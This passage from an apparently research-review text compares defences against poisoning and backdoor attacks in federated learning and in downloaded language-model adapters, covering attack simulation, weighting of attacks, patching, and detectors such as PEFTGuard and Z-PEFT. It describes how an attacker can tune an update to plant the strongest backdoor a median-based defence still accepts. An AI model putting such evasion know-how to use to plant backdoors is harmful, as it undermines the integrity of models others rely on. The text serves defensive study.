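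Part of the loss may come from less practice per attack. Li and colleagues sampled 1,000 attacks over the whole simulation, so each type would get about 500 if there were two types but only about 143 if there were seven. A defender who widens the domain should therefore expect to need more simulation. The comparison does not show whether meta-SG+ is better prepared for unfamiliar attacks, because its domain included every attack in the test.

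### What each way of widening the domain covers

The simplest approach is to simulate a list of known attacks, as Wan and Chen do. The defender knows exactly which attacks the simulation contains and can measure protection against each one. Protection against other attacks depends on whether they disturb the same parameters as a listed attack.

Randomising the settings covers many versions of one kind of attack with little extra work. Jumbo learning used this approach to prepare a detector for patches of unknown shape and position. The random draws must still include the right sort of variation, and random noise did not provide it in the patch tests by Geiping and colleagues.

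Training worst-case attackers, as meta-SG does, covers new attack methods that share a familiar aim. These attackers do not have to use reinforcement learning. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) describes attacks tailored to particular defences. Against a defence that rejects updates too far from the median, for example, the attacker moves its update back and forth between the harmful version and the centre of the honest updates until it finds the strongest backdoor that the defence still accepts. A defender could use the same search to create hard training examples, but they would be the worst case only for a particular aim and set of permitted actions.

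None of these three approaches covers a new aim unless the defender anticipates it. Otherwise the defender has to wait for the attack to appear and then update the simulation, so an operator will probably need to combine the approaches.

### How much each attack should count

After choosing the attacks, the defender must decide how much weight each gets in training. The earlier example with a single setting x shows how much this matters. The damage is x² under attack A and 4(x − 10)² under attack B. If the weights are w_A and w_B, training for the average means

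choose x to minimise w_A x² + w_B · 4(x − 10)²,

while training for the worst case means

choose x to minimise the larger of x² and 4(x − 10)².

| Training objective | Best x | Damage under A | Damage under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 8 | 64 | 16 |
| Average, 90% of the weight on A | 3.1 | 9.5 | 192 |
| Worst case | 6.7 | 44 | 44 |

If attacks arrive in the proportions the defender assumed, training for the average is best. With 90% of the weight on A, the expected damage is about 28, compared with 44 for the worst-case setting. But an attacker who knows the defence would choose B every time and do damage of 192. Basing the weights on past frequencies is therefore risky when the attacker can easily change methods.

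The worst-case setting is also the one the defender would get by averaging with two-thirds of the weight on A. These weights make the defender's best average result worse than any other weights would. This suggests a practical method of repeatedly raising the weight of whichever attack currently does the most damage and retraining.

Worst-case training can work poorly when one attack does heavy damage whatever the setting. Suppose the defender adds an attack C that always does damage of 200. The worst case is then 200 for every x between about 3 and 14, so within that range the objective doesn't favour settings that work better against A and B. The defender could avoid this by measuring how much worse each result is than the best one possible against that attack. Li and colleagues make the related objection that preparing for the worst case often leads to an overly conservative defence that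 cannot adapt.

Meta-RL combines the two objectives by training against a best-responding attacker of each type and averaging over the types. The experiments drew types with equal probability, so the number of types in each category determined its weight. With five types, clean training had 20% of the weight, untargeted attacks 40% and backdoors 40%. Adding five more versions of IPM would leave clean training with 10% and backdoors with 20%, even though the real threat had not changed. A defender can prevent this by first setting a weight for each aim, then dividing it among the methods with that aim.

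Adaptation makes a poor choice of weights less harmful. If the defender in the example puts 90% of the weight on A and can take one gradient step of size 0.1 after the attack begins, the best starting point is about x = 0.27. The damage under B after the step is then about 15, compared with 192 for a defender that cannot adapt. The defender still needs to recognise from its observations that it is facing B.

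Results for several attacks should include the worst as well as the average. When Fang and colleagues tested seven attacks, the trimmed mean had an average error rate of 19%, but 42% under the attack designed against it. With FoundationFL's synthetic updates, the average was 7% and the highest was 9%. One of the seven was a backdoor, which succeeded 3% of the time against FoundationFL, but only 15% even against plain averaging. FoundationFL has no attack domain, so a defence trained on many pseudo-attacks should have to beat it, not just the plain median or trimmed mean, to justify the extra work of simulation.

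### Updating the defence as new attacks appear

To issue the kind of security patch that Wan and Chen suggest, the defender would run the simulation three more times for each new attack and retrain the encoders. The recorded updates from old attacks remain usable as long as the model's architecture stays the same. Patching the meta-Stackelberg defence takes more computation, because the defender would have to continue or repeat a simulation of many thousands of rounds.

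Wan and Chen did not test such a patch, but in their mixed-training results, adding the omniscient attack to the backdoor examples raised the backdoor's success rate from 13% to 38% with four attackers. An operator should therefore retest every old attack after each update, with large groups of attackers as well as small ones.

Research on altered test images has examined a similar problem. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) starts with a CIFAR-10 classifier trained against small changes to every pixel. Three more attacks then appear one at a time, including one that distorts the image's shape and one that shifts its colours. The defender either fine-tunes the existing model for 25 epochs (passes through the data) on each new attack or trains a new model for 100 epochs on all known attacks. The models trained from scratch minimise the average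 loss over the attacks, the largest loss, or the loss on a randomly chosen attack.

Making three updates by fine-tuning would take 75 epochs, compared with 300 for training from scratch each time. The largest-loss version also takes more computation per epoch, because the defender has to run every attack on every image to find the most damaging one.

The same experiments measure union accuracy, the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every attack. This can be much lower than average accuracy. If each of two attacks leaves 60% of images correct, the average is 60%, but union accuracy could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. In these experiments, the attacker alters images after training, so the results may not apply to poisoning. However, a similar measure, such as the share of models that stay accurate and free of backdoors under every attack tested, would suit poisoning defences.

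An update also comes too late for the first victims, because someone must notice the attack and work out how to simulate it. This is difficult when a backdoor leaves accuracy unchanged. Models that learned the backdoor before the update keep it until someone repairs them. If the defender builds the update from examples that attackers supplied, the update is open to the tampering that Huang and colleagues demonstrated.

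### Single detectors and held-out attacks

Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) argue in *Z-PEFT* that people who download adapters for language models need a single detector for all attacks, tasks and adapter types rather than a specialised one, because they do not know in advance which to expect.

PEFTGuard's results suggest how much accuracy such a detector might lose. The versions that Sun and colleagues trained on three attacks at once could also detect a fourth. On the three training attacks, their accuracy was 93% to 100%, compared with 98% to 100% for detectors that specialised in one. The loss was at most about seven percentage points, which is a good trade for a user who expects unfamiliar attacks. The broader detectors' different training method may explain part of the loss.

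Z-PEFT instead limits what the detector can learn. Raw weights contain many details specific to a particular trigger, and a detector that relies on those details may fail on a different one. Pitzalis and colleagues describe the adapter's effect on each attention head with 16 numbers: the eight largest singular values and eight summaries, such as how far the largest value dominates. For Llama-2-7B, this gives the detector about 49,000 inputs, compared with a billion or more for PEFTGuard. A linear classifier then scores each adapter.

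In tests on adapters that sort news stories, the researchers trained detectors on one of four attacks and tested them on the other three. Z-PEFT's AUC averaged 87% over the 12 combinations, compared with 82% for PEFTGuard. Z-PEFT did better than PEFTGuard in eight combinations and worse in four, and its lowest AUC was 60%. The detector by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, which had made no mistakes in its original tests, mostly scored between 37% and 64%, even on attacks from its training set.

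Z-PEFT's smaller input therefore helps on average, but it does not make training on a single attack safe. The AUC also measures only how well a detector ranks adapters. To calculate accuracy, Pitzalis and colleagues set the threshold using the true number of poisoned adapters in the test set, which a real user would not know.

A contest with a private test set also suggests that the general problem is hard. Entrants had to detect several types of backdoor in image classifiers trained on various datasets, using at most one minute of computation per model. *No Trust Issues Here* (2025) describes the second-place entry, which used no prior information about the attacks. It classified 78% of the models correctly, compared with 79% for the winner and 65% for the tenth-place team. These scores are well below the near-perfect results that detectors often achieve on attacks their designers chose.
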